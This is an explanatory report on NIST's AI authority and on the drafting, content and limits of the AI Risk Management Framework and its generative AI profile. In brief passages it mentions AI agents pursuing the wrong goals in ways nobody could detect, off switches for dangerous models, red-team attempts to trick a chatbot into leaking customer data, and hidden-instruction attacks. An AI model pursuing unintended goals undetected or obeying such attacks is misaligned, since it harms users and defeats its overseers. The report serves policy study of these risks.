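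In late 2022, NIST could have tested whether a company's unreleased language model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The Director could have treated this as AI safety research and signed a cooperative research agreement, under which a company and a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and results. NIST could then have borrowed the model, built a copy of a hospital network, and recorded how far people got with and without the model's help.

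The Act's wording fits this test less well than it first appears. The Act deals mostly with whether an AI system works properly and resists attack. The testbed clause, for example, mentions attacks on AI systems but not attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. A model could be accurate, reliable and hard to tamper with, and still be dangerous because it gives excellent advice on hacking. The Director could probably have relied on the general reference to safety, or on the power to add any subject critical to trustworthy AI, but would have had to decide that the test belonged there.

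The larger obstacles were practical:

- **Access.** The company could refuse to lend the model. If it agreed, it could insist on conditions, such as how long NIST kept the model or what NIST could publish.
- **Duty.** No provision required NIST to run the test. A director with other priorities could leave frontier models alone and still comply with the Act.
- **Enforcement.** If the model turned out to be dangerous, NIST could tell the company and perhaps the public, but it could not delay the release.

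Voluntary access had worked for face recognition partly because a good score helped a vendor sell its software. The developer of a general-purpose model had less to gain from a government test of how useful the model was to criminals. Section 5301 also has no equivalent of the 2014 cybersecurity law's rule barring regulators from using what a company tells NIST against that company, so a cautious developer would have had to look for that protection in the agreement or in other laws.

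Later events support the view that NIST had this permission. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without a new statute, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A 2026 bill in Congress would have amended the 2020 Act to include the center.

Throughout this period, the Act provided that the Director "may" establish testbeds but did not require it, so whether NIST had to provide them depended on the president. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told NIST to make sure that testing environments were available for AI. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

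### Was the voluntary design a strength?

Tabassi presented NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. She said NIST's open and collaborative way of working produces resources that are "trusted, and therefore, widely used". Wiley Rein similarly told its clients in January 2021 that NIST's voluntary work on cybersecurity was "enormously influential" in the private sector. The firm also expected NIST's definitions to have wider effects if regulators adopted them.

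The state of the science also supports Congress's choice of a voluntary document. A binding rule needs something measurable to enforce, and in 2019 NIST had described the ability to measure trustworthiness as limited. If Congress had ordered NIST to write compulsory limits for AI safety in 2020, NIST would probably have had to base them on weak evidence, and they would have been harder to correct than a voluntary document.

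These are good reasons for making the framework voluntary, but they do not explain why the measurement work was also optional. Tabassi told the subcommittee that NIST's current efforts were "only a small portion" of the research needed to test and evaluate trustworthy AI. Congress could have required NIST to do more of that research without regulating any company.

Outsiders also saw gaps. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, published a report on holding AI developers to account. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) quotes a commenter who called the lack of a standard reporting framework "one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability". NIST's overdue work on data sets would have supplied part of that framework. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed going further in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*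 (2025), which would add a section to the 2020 Act under which NIST "shall" develop AI standards that include minimum requirements.

Much of the later policy kept the voluntary approach. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill has a title on "voluntary" AI standards, metrics, evaluation tools and testbeds. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reported on a June 2026 order that allows but does not require developers to give the government access to models before release.

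NIST's record on the data duties is a reason to doubt that stronger wording would have been enough. Congress used "shall" and set a deadline for both duties, yet NIST appears to have missed both deadlines. Section 5301 has no penalty for missing a deadline and does not require NIST to report whether it met one. Without staff and money, NIST could also have failed to carry out a duty to build safety benchmarks, and even with such a duty it would have depended on companies for access to unreleased models.

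## How was the AI Risk Management Framework written?

Congress had ordered NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework by 1 January 2023. NIST wrote it much as it had written the Cybersecurity Framework, by publishing drafts and inviting anyone to comment. The drafts and many of the comments are on NIST's website, so outsiders can trace how the text changed and, less reliably, why.

### Eighteen months of drafts

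NIST began the framework on 29 July 2021 with a request for information that proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI. In October it held a three-day workshop and released *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft meant to clarify how characteristics differ from principles. NIST's eight-page *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) followed on 13 December and set out the framework's basic structure.

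The first full draft came out on 17 March 2022 and the second on 18 August. People had about six weeks to send written comments on the concept paper and on each draft, and NIST held workshops in March and October 2022. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Frank Lucas, by then the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, both spoke at the launch, according to NIST (2022).

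The framework lists outcomes, and a companion document called the Playbook suggests actions for reaching them. The Playbook lagged behind the framework. In March 2022 NIST had only promised a "Practice Guide", so people commenting on the framework's first draft had to judge the outcomes without advice on how to reach them. The Playbook draft of August 2022 covered two of the framework's four functions, FedScoop reported. NIST released the complete version on 30 March 2023, according to its *AI RMF Development* (2021).

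### What changed between versions

The four functions stayed the same from the concept paper onwards. An organisation maps the risks of an AI system, measures them, manages them, and governs the whole process through policies and clear responsibilities. Each function has categories, which are broad outcomes, and NIST later divided these into more specific subcategories. The table shows what changed between versions.

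| | Concept paper | First draft | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of trustworthy AI | No list | Twelve, in three classes | Seven, in one list | Seven, in a new order |
| Risk | Likelihood and consequences, good or bad | Extent of a negative influence | Likelihood and size of consequences, good or bad | As in the second draft |
| Place of Govern | Last | Last | First | First |
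| Acceptable level of risk | No section | "Risk thresholds", left to others | "Risk tolerance", left to others | As in the second draft |
| Categories | 12 examples | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Subcategories | None | 44 | 60 | 72 |

The characteristics of trustworthy AI changed the most between drafts. The first draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), classed accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience as "technical", meaning that developers controlled them directly and might measure them with standard tests. It classed explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias as "socio-technical", and NIST wrote that these "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". It listed fairness, accountability and transparency as "guiding principles".

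Six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, called the split between technical and socio-technical risks problematic in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). They asked why NIST had chosen its three principles and left out others, such as the European Union's principle of human agency and oversight. They also noticed that NIST's introduction listed equity, while a later section listed transparency instead.

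NIST dropped the classes in its second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The draft described trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, fair with bias managed, secure and resilient, transparent and accountable, explainable and interpretable, and privacy-enhanced. Version 1.0 lists the same seven characteristics but puts fairness last.

The single list is better in one way, because NIST's own face recognition tests had shown that a "technical" property like accuracy depends on whose faces the software analyzes. But unlike the new list, the old classes also showed which properties had standard tests.

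Avanade, a technology consultancy, wrote comments in the margins of both drafts. It complained that "accountable" describes the people behind a system and that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan, but NIST kept both terms.

NIST changed its definition of risk twice while writing the framework. The concept paper defined it as "the composite measure of an event's probability of occurring and the consequences", and the consequences could be good. The first draft defined it as "the extent to which an entity is negatively influenced" by a possible event. NIST returned to the composite measure in the second draft and kept it for version 1.0. Under this definition, the risks of a hiring program include both the chance that it discriminates and the chance that it finds good applicants whom managers would overlook. Avanade replied that most risk managers do not work this way, and asked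 NIST to explain why the approach was best.

No version of the framework has a formula for combining probability and consequences. Multiplying them, the obvious method, gives a one-in-10,000 chance of harming 100,000 people the same weight as the certainty of harming ten. Many people would not treat those alike, and the difference mattered when commenters began arguing about catastrophes.

NIST originally listed the Govern function last "to emphasize its importance as a continual requirement". This was an odd choice, because readers could easily take the last item for the last step. In the second draft, NIST moved it to the front and wrote that most users would start mapping risks after they had put governance in place. That order is more practical, since a company cannot accept or reject a risk until somebody has the authority to decide.

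NIST never gave a number for how much risk is acceptable. It wrote in the first draft that the framework "does not prescribe risk thresholds or values". In the second draft, it replaced "thresholds" with "tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. A threshold is more concrete. In Avanade's example, a company running a customer service chatbot might count how many customers a day ask for a human, and start a review when the number reaches 20. NIST conceded in both drafts that a risk framework might not be "readily applicable" where people had not settled what was acceptable. Avanade instead asked for simple guidance on setting a tolerance.

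NIST had also planned "implementation tiers", borrowed from the Cybersecurity Framework, to help organisations judge whether their processes and resources were sufficient. It left them out of the first draft and asked whether people wanted them. The Berkeley researchers said many users would get little value from tiers, and leaving them out might avoid confusion with the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act. NIST never restored them, so a company using the framework has no official scale for rating how well it is doing.

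At least one subcategory became less strict as NIST added more of them. One outcome in the first draft was that "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks", ideally as judged by an independent third party or by experts who had not built the system. In the second draft, the assessment of benefits and impacts only had to be based on analysis, so a hospital could achieve the outcome with a careful study showing that its X-ray program did more harm than good. NIST left the item out of version 1.0, which has a more general outcome about deciding whether to proceed.

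### Who commented, and what they wanted

NIST received about 400 sets of comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). At the launch, Alondra Nelson, a senior official at the White House science office, said her office had also given "extensive input and insight".

NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about 90 entries, including those from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the German federal cybersecurity agency, health insurers, the Recording Industry Association of America and many individuals. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has about 75, including those from DeepMind and Hugging Face. Companies and their trade associations are the largest group on both lists. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Innocence Project appear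 only on the second.

Companies mostly liked NIST's work. Amazon Web Services praised the second draft as "pro-innovation" and more useful than a single framework for everybody. NIST had added "pro-innovation" to the framework's stated aims in that draft, next to "voluntary". AI developers had similar views. DeepMind supported "flexible and voluntary AI standards" in *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*.

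The software trade group BSA also wanted help identifying the "consequential" systems that deserved a full assessment, such as by asking whether a system could seriously injure someone or threaten their rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to cover risks that nobody can measure, and to suggest reasonable precautions that would not hold back investment. In version 1.0, NIST asks organisations to consider ways of tracking risks for which metrics do not yet exist. The Berkeley group wanted this too, though out of concern about disasters rather than the Chamber's concern about costs to business.

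Civil liberties groups were more concerned with whether a system should exist at all. The ACLU asked for more guidance on that decision, including how to compare an AI system with alternatives that do not use AI. It also wanted NIST to address the conflict between an organisation's desire for profit and the interests of an unequal society, and thought the draft might be too influenced by "tech-solutionist ideals".

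The ACLU's point about profit is strong. NIST did include a step for deciding whether to proceed, but the company that hopes to sell the system makes that decision, and better wording would not change its incentives.

In *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) credited NIST with covering more kinds of harm, including risks to racial equity, and expected the guidance to improve practice at most businesses. EPIC also repeated that regulation or legislation was urgently needed.

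### The missing passage on catastrophic risk

In the concept paper, NIST had written that dealing with "catastrophic risks to society" should involve managing the aggregate of unlikely, high-consequence effects and ensuring "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment means making such systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

The word "aggregate" matters because a risk can look negligible to each organisation and still be large for society. If 1,000 organisations each run an AI system with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the probability of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

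NIST left the passage out of the first draft. The draft still gave examples of large harms, such as damage to the financial system, but no longer mentioned catastrophe or alignment. In a letter of 28 April 2022, the Berkeley group asked NIST to restore those references. Anthony Barrett, a risk analyst and visiting scholar at the university, led the group, which also included Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral candidate in AI.

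They argued that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM could underlie many products at once, so one flaw might cause several essential services to fail together. They also pointed out that NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems already had a scale on which an event could have a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or the nation, so mentioning catastrophe in the AI framework would not be new for the agency.

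NIST had reason to be cautious because it wanted guidance that many organisations could follow. A small company can check whether its hiring program rejects too many women, but would struggle to estimate the chance of a national disaster. NIST had said that high-level principles would need to be turned into practical steps, and it had limited staff to do that work.

### Barrett and colleagues' proposal

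*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered practical steps, written as text that NIST could insert into version 1.0. Each idea had to be clear, affordable, compatible with the risk management that businesses already did, and likely to remain usable for about ten years. The researchers put ideas that needed more research on a list for later versions.

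They thought four pieces of guidance were ready. The first was to list a system's intended uses and the ways people might misuse it, by accident or on purpose. A team including security staff would do this at each major stage of the system's life and at least once a year. The second was to look for possible catastrophes when assessing risk, even where nobody could yet estimate their probability. The third was to check the effects on human rights, using existing United Nations principles for business. The fourth was to report risk factors and incidents to the people affected, without giving attackers useful details.

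For the second piece, they adapted the impact scale from NIST's older guide, which has five levels from "very low" to "very high". They added factors that could make an event catastrophic for society, such as linked failures across critical infrastructure, bias affecting much of a population, and badly specified goals. For example, a social media company might set its recommendation program to maximise time spent on the site, and the program might learn to show people extremist content.

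The scale does not distinguish well between the most harmful events. An event has "high" impact if it causes severe or catastrophic harm, which includes a loss of life, and "very high" impact if it has several such effects. A car accident that kills one person could therefore be "high", and a factory fire and the collapse of a national power grid could both be "very high". Barrett and colleagues partly addressed this by suggesting that developers of the most advanced models also estimate harm in numbers, such as expected deaths, which would separate events of very different sizes.

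Their most ambitious proposal, listed for later, was for NIST to write a profile for cutting-edge general-purpose AI. A profile is a version of the framework adapted to a particular use. This one would apply in full only to the few developers of such models. Companies building products on those models would follow a few parts of it, and makers of small, narrow systems could ignore it. These limits answered the objection that guidance on catastrophes would burden everybody.

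The suggestions for the profile were unusually concrete for 2022:

- Developers would increase the computing power used in training by no more than about three times at each step, and test the model after every step. Reaching 100 times the starting level would take at least five steps, since four triplings give only 81.
- They would consider installing off switches in data centres before training, in case a model behaved dangerously.
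- They would set limits beyond which they would not develop or deploy a system. One example was an AI agent that could cause physical harm and had a substantial chance of pursuing the wrong goals in a way nobody could prevent or detect.
- The original developer would assess dangers early in development and forbid high-stakes misuse, while companies building on the model would assess their own applications.

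Leading companies already did some of this. Barrett and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 in stages and listed ways people might misuse it. They had less evidence that the measures would work. They gave reasons for the threefold limit but no experiment showing that dangerous abilities would appear gradually enough for testers to catch them. They acknowledged that detecting hazardous abilities in more advanced systems might be difficult or impossible.

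### What reached version 1.0

NIST never restored the passage from the concept paper, but it brought back the word "catastrophic" in the second draft. There it wrote that where an AI system presents the highest risk, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", developers should in some cases stop work safely until they have reduced the risk enough. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) keeps this advice in slightly firmer wording, with "in some cases" changed to "in cases" and "the highest risk" to "unacceptable negative risk levels".

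This is the framework's strongest sentence on the subject, but it is hard to apply because each organisation decides for itself what is unacceptable and NIST did not define "catastrophic". A developer who thinks a disaster unlikely could read the sentence and carry on. The impact scale, though imperfect, would have given that developer or a critic something to check the judgment against.

Other parts of the proposal have close matches in version 1.0. NIST added that mapping should help organisations anticipate risks of using AI "beyond intended use", which covers part of the first piece of guidance. It also added an outcome about telling affected communities of incidents and errors, as the fourth piece suggested. The main table of harms includes damage to the environment and to interconnected systems such as supply chains. The Berkeley letter had asked for harms to society and the environment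 to be clearer.

Similar wording does not prove that the Berkeley researchers persuaded NIST, because other commenters asked for similar things and some of these ideas were in earlier drafts. Version 1.0 leaves out an impact scale, a limit on increases in computing power, off switches for data centres and any mention of aligning ever more powerful systems.

In February 2023 Barrett and colleagues revised their paper to show where each suggestion could fit under the framework's new subcategories. Most fitted under two broad subcategories, one on understanding a system's uses and the other on judging the likelihood and size of its effects. Companies using the framework could therefore follow the paper's advice without being required to. The researchers still thought that NIST had mainly mentioned catastrophic risks as a challenge and given little detailed guidance on them.

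Their idea of a profile was more successful. In version 1.0, NIST encourages profiles, including ones for large language models. It published one for generative AI in July 2024, after President Biden's executive order called for it.

From the concept paper through every round of comments, NIST asked for decisions by "demographically and disciplinarily diverse" teams. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from the framework. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page now has a notice that a revised version is in progress.

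## What does the framework ask of organisations, and how much does it measure?

In the first half of version 1.0 of the framework, NIST explains what it means by risk and by trustworthy AI. In the second half, it lists 72 outcomes for organisations to work towards, such as having a way to switch off a system that isn't working as intended. The same list is meant for hospitals, banks and games studios, because the framework covers every industry and every kind of AI.

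### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. To estimate a risk, an organisation therefore needs at least two numbers, and it has to find both itself.

The purpose of managing risks is to produce AI with seven characteristics. The table paraphrases NIST's explanation of each.

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it |
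|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system suits its intended use, and it keeps working for a given time under given conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out people without permission and copes with attacks and unexpected changes |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs |
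| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it produces its outputs and what the outputs mean |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting what others can observe |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The people responsible for it deal with harmful bias and discrimination |

Some of these definitions are easier to turn into measurements than others. NIST took its definition of reliability from an international standard, and the definition refers to time and conditions, which a tester can record. NIST gives testers nothing similar for fairness, and says standards of fairness can be difficult to define because perceptions differ among cultures. It doesn't define accountability, writing only that accountability "presupposes transparency".

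The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, so a program for diagnosing a rare disease might make more mistakes if its developers removed patients' ages and home towns from the records. A hospital could measure the gain in privacy and the loss of accuracy, but NIST notes that such measurements don't settle which matters more.

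NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This rule improves on the weighted average in its 2021 draft about user trust. But to find the weakest of the seven characteristics, a company has to rate them all on a common scale, which NIST doesn't provide.

### The four functions

NIST sorts the 72 outcomes, which it calls subcategories, into 19 categories and four functions. The counts in this table come from NIST's *AI RMF Core*.

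| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Describes the system, its uses, and whom it might help or harm |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests the system and tracks its risks |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to go ahead, reduces risks and responds to failures |

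An organisation does most of Govern once, for all its AI, and can then work through the other functions for each system. By the end of Map it should know enough to make a first decision about whether to build or buy the system at all. NIST says the subcategories aren't a checklist. Organisations may apply only some of them, and once they have a governance structure they may take the functions in any order.

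### Inside the Measure function

In the first category of Measure, the organisation picks ways to measure its risks, starting with the most serious, and records any risks it will not or cannot measure. It regularly checks whether its metrics still suit the system, with help from outside assessors or staff who were not the system's main developers.

The second category covers testing and has 13 subcategories. The organisation records its test sets and tools, tests the system in conditions like those in which people will use it, and monitors it after release. It evaluates the system for each trustworthy characteristic and for environmental impact. It also checks whether the tests are effective.

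In the third category, the organisation tracks risks over time, including those that nobody yet knows how to measure, and gives users a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. In the fourth, it asks experts and affected communities whether its measurements reflect how the system performs in use.

In the Measure function, NIST asks organisations for the four things a measurement needs: metrics, repeatable processes, comparisons with benchmarks and measures of uncertainty. It doesn't specify any of them. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories call for documentation, and only one requires a result to stay within a limit. For that one, organisations must show that a system's remaining safety risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which they set themselves.

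NIST's Playbook is more specific. Its *Measure* chapter suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's errors and record the metrics they considered but did not use. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, written for EPIC, Winters and Fergusson (2023) grouped the chapter's suggestions into four recommendations. Their list includes some metrics that the Playbook names, such as k-anonymity. When k = 5, this means that everybody in a data set shares their identifying details with at least four other people in it. For security, the suggestions include recording how long testers take to get past a system's defences.

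The Playbook names fairness metrics that can conflict, and NIST leaves organisations to choose between them. It mentions both demographic parity (selecting the same share of each group) and equalized odds (having the same error rates for each group). Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 from another. A program that picks exactly the qualified people satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors, but it fails demographic parity, because it selects 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. To select 35 percent of each, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first group and accept 15 unqualified people from the second.

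In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST says the framework should offer "metrics" for AI risk along with definitions and terminology. The main text mentions false positive and false negative rates but sets no targets for them. NIST nevertheless described the framework as "measurable" in a 2023 slide presentation.

### A customer service chatbot

Suppose a phone company wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills and refunds. It buys access to a language model from an AI developer, connects the model to its help pages, and expects 100,000 conversations a month.

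Under Govern, the company adds the chatbot to its inventory of AI systems and makes its executives responsible for decisions about the risks. It plans what to do if the model it bought fails. It also decides how much risk management the chatbot needs, given its risk tolerance. That tolerance is the first number the framework doesn't supply, so the company has to decide for itself how many misled customers a month it will accept.

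Under Map, the company describes who will use the chatbot and what information the chatbot lacks. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each possible harm, drawing on similar systems and public incident reports. If 3 percent of customers get wrong advice about refunds and each loses $40 on average, the harm comes to $120,000 a month. But the company has no reliable error rate before testing, and $40 may be far too low for a customer who misses a payment and loses phone service. NIST gives no method for estimating either figure.

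Under Measure, the company tests the chatbot on 1,000 questions from past customers, and its staff mark 30 of the answers wrong. The company reports an error rate of 3 percent and, as NIST wants, includes the uncertainty, a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.1 percent. This means between 1,900 and 4,100 customers a month could get a wrong answer.

The phone company could have picked another metric. If only eight of the chatbot's 30 mistakes on 1,000 questions involved money, the company could report a serious error rate of 0.8 percent. It could also tell the chatbot to decline difficult questions. If the chatbot then answered 700 questions and got seven wrong, its error rate would be 1 percent, but 300 customers would have no answer. NIST fixed the metric for its speech tests before anyone ran a system, whereas the phone company can choose its metric after seeing the results. If the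 company followed the Playbook's suggestion to record unused metrics, there would be some record of this choice.

For the security test, the company hires people to trick the chatbot into revealing other customers' details, and all 500 attempts fail. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the company could be 95 percent confident that this chance was below about 0.6 percent. But real attackers look for whatever works, and once one finds a successful trick, others can repeat it. Measure calls for the company to evaluate security but doesn't specify how many attempts are enough or what kinds to try.

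To test for fairness, the company would want to know whether the chatbot makes more mistakes with customers who write in a second language. It may not know which customers those are, and it has to decide for itself how large a difference is acceptable. To assess the environmental impact of training the model, it would need energy figures from the supplier.

Under Manage, the company decides whether to launch. It can reduce, avoid or accept each important risk, or transfer it to somebody else. It needs a way to deactivate the chatbot, but NIST does not say how many bad answers should trigger this. The company also has to monitor the model it bought, because the supplier may update it, and the results from the 1,000 questions might then no longer hold. The company again decides how much of the testing to repeat.

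Two phone companies with identical chatbots could follow every step of the framework and reach opposite decisions. That might be reasonable if one company serves more vulnerable customers. But a regulator or customer could not use the companies' results to compare the chatbots, whereas a police force can use NIST's face recognition tests to compare vendors.

### Why there are no standard metrics

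NIST lists seven difficulties in measuring AI risk, and the phone company would run into all of them. Its supplier may have tested the model with different metrics or may not disclose how it tested. The supplier's results also come from before the company added its help pages, and risks can change between stages. New risks may emerge after the launch, for example if customers start asking the chatbot for advice about their debts. The model is also inscrutable, so staff can't easily find out why it gave a wrong answer.

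Past questions may not resemble the ones customers type when they are angry or in a hurry. NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from those in real settings, as speech engineers had found with their recognisers.

The company also needs a human baseline, which means giving its employees the same questions under normal working conditions. If they get 5 percent wrong, a chatbot that gets 3 percent wrong is an improvement. The comparison would still be imperfect, because an employee might notice that a customer is asking about the wrong bill, and a test of written answers would miss this.

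Experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. NIST adds that metrics can be too simple, can hide differences between groups, and can be gamed. It also cautions that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low. A company that leaves an unmeasured risk out of its calculations is in effect treating it as zero.

These are good reasons for not issuing one set of metrics for all AI, but weaker reasons for offering none. NIST's face recognition tests also covered inscrutable software from outside suppliers, and they produced useful numbers because NIST had fixed the task, the data and the metric. It could have done something similar for a few common uses, such as ranking job applicants. Version 1.0 instead leaves particular uses to profiles, and mentions hiring and fair housing as possible subjects.

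### Setting limits and stopping

NIST does not set a risk tolerance. It says organisations should follow any set by law or industry rules, and otherwise "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

The framework's advice that work "should cease" on a system with unacceptable risks nevertheless looks like a limit. NIST's examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risks that are "present".

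These two positions don't fit together well. If the examples are fixed limits, NIST has set a tolerance for catastrophe without specifying a probability. Under a literal reading, a catastrophic risk is present even if its chance is one in a billion, and NIST presumably did not mean that a project should stop for that.

The passage is also easy to miss, because it appears in the explanatory first half of the document and not in the tables of 72 outcomes. The closest outcome, in Manage, is that the organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed, but it doesn't list any conditions for stopping.

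### Did version 1.0 meet the 2020 Act's requirements?

As the Act required, Version 1.0 is voluntary and doesn't prescribe products. It describes in general terms the best practices that Congress wanted, and the Playbook gives more detail.

The framework defines or describes most of the terms that the Act listed, including safety, robustness and interpretability. It defines validation but not verification, although it uses both words throughout, and it does not define ethics. NIST published a separate glossary in 2023 that covers more terms.

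Version 1.0 contains none of the case studies that Congress had asked for. NIST later put examples of how organisations use the framework on a separate website, its Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, which opened in March 2023. These examples partly meet the requirement. The delay was probably unavoidable, since nobody could have used version 1.0 before it was published, although NIST could have commissioned trials of the second draft, published five months earlier, and included the results.

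### Evidence of use and effect

Some evidence shows that other organisations have taken up the framework. According to NIST (2025), by January 2025 it was available in Japanese and Arabic, and the State Department had published a profile on AI and human rights for governments, companies and civil society groups. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile intended to help operators of critical infrastructure decide how to manage the AI they use.

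None of this shows how many organisations follow the framework, or how closely. An organisation can cite the framework after adopting five of the 72 outcomes. The examples on NIST's website are also weak evidence, because organisations that have used the framework successfully are more likely to offer one.

In version 1.0, NIST said that evaluating the framework's effectiveness would be "part of future NIST activities", including finding ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It encouraged users to evaluate their own results in the meantime, and promised to share findings widely. In mid-2026, NIST's main page for the framework pointed readers to profiles and examples of use, but included no results from such an evaluation.

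The framework would be difficult to evaluate well. Comparing companies that use it with companies that don't would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it. A better design would follow companies before and after adoption, or help a randomly chosen group adopt it earlier than the rest. Either design would need an outcome measured the same way at every company, such as the number of wrongly rejected loan applicants. The framework does not include such a measure, so evaluators would have to agree on one first.

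NIST's newer testing programme, AITE, could give a company a neutral score to use under Measure if the company's task were among its tests. None of the first three tests is about customer service, so the phone company could not use AITE yet.

### Voluntary and hard to audit

EPIC and other civil liberties groups wanted more than voluntary guidance, and NIST concedes part of their argument, writing that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. The phone company saves money with every employee its chatbot replaces, while its customers bear most of the harm from the chatbot's mistakes. If the company follows every step of the framework honestly, it will understand this conflict better but still have the same reasons to launch.

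The best reply is that others can supply the incentives. Ohio gave companies a legal reason to follow the Cybersecurity Framework, and a legislature could do the same for this one. But that would make the second objection, that nobody can audit compliance, more serious.

An auditor needs a requirement that somebody can pass or fail. One outcome in the Govern function is that legal requirements involving AI are "understood, managed, and documented". An auditor can check for a document, but would find it much harder to check whether anybody understood the requirements. Organisations also choose which outcomes to adopt, so two companies might truthfully claim to use the framework and have no outcomes in common.

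The provision on independent assessment has a similar gap. Either outside assessors or employees who weren't front-line developers of the system can check the measurements. A company can therefore satisfy the framework without a neutral scorer, which all of NIST's own testing, from speech to face recognition, depended on.

NIST deliberately made the framework flexible, and a small business would struggle with strict requirements that suited a large bank. To check its progress, an organisation can write a Current Profile of how it manages AI risks now and a Target Profile of how it wants to manage them, then plan how to close the gaps. This helps with planning, but a company can set itself an easy target.

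The documents could matter most after something goes wrong. If the phone company had recorded its decision not to measure errors for customers with poor English, a court or regulator could later read that record. This possibility might make companies more careful, but it might also lead their lawyers to advise against writing such decisions down.

### The generative AI profile

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks before version 1.0 came out and about two months after comments on the last draft had closed. The framework therefore reflects little public experience with chatbots. NIST knew of this gap. An appendix lists "the challenging risks related to generative AI" among the problems that earlier guidance could not handle, and also mentions the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail.

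On 26 July 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI to help organisations identify the risks particular to it. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions, arranged under the framework's subcategories. Several of the risks apply directly to the phone company. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated false answers. Others involve attacks such as hidden instructions, and components bought from suppliers.

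The profile also covers the misuse of AI, which the framework hardly does. One of the 12 risks it lists is that a model might make it easier to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST suggests that developers plan how to test for this risk, and for whether a model could help with cyberattacks, before they build highly capable models.

On measurement, the profile improves less on version 1.0. It suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and check them before approving a release, but NIST doesn't supply the thresholds. It also warns that current testing before release may be inadequate, and that a model that does well in exams designed for people may not work reliably in the same field. The phone company would have a better list of things to test for but would still have to decide what counts as passing.

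### The revision and the bills

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, but the AI Action Plan's instruction to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change brought changes forward. NIST hasn't said whether the new version will be numbered 1.1 (a minor revision) or 2.0 (a major one). NIST says the Playbook will change after the framework does.

Version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", so the instruction affects less of it than it might seem to. The closest it comes to mentioning climate change is a subcategory of the Measure function on environmental impact. The generative AI profile covers misinformation as part of a risk called "information integrity".

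Diversity, by contrast, is the subject of one of the six categories in Govern. That category has subcategories on making decisions with a diverse team and on defining people's roles in overseeing AI, the second of which NIST would presumably want to keep somewhere. Map also has a subcategory on demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context.

If NIST only removes these passages, organisations will still evaluate systems for fairness and bias under Measure. If it also weakens the subcategory covering those evaluations, they would lose a reason to look for differences between demographic groups like the ones NIST found in its 2019 face recognition study.

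In 2023, Senators Mark Warner and Jerry Moran introduced a bill to make federal agencies use the framework. In January 2024, Axios' *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024) reported that Ted Lieu and three other House members were about to introduce a matching bill. Industry groups and academics supported the idea, arguing that the government should set a good example and help make practices more uniform. In August 2025, Lieu proposed a version as an amendment to the annual defence act.

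Lieu tried again on 14 May 2026, introducing a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. It went to the House Science Committee. Lieu is also working with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a much broader bill, the American Leadership in AI Act. It covers AI standards and evaluation as well as risk management in federal agencies, PYMNTS reported.

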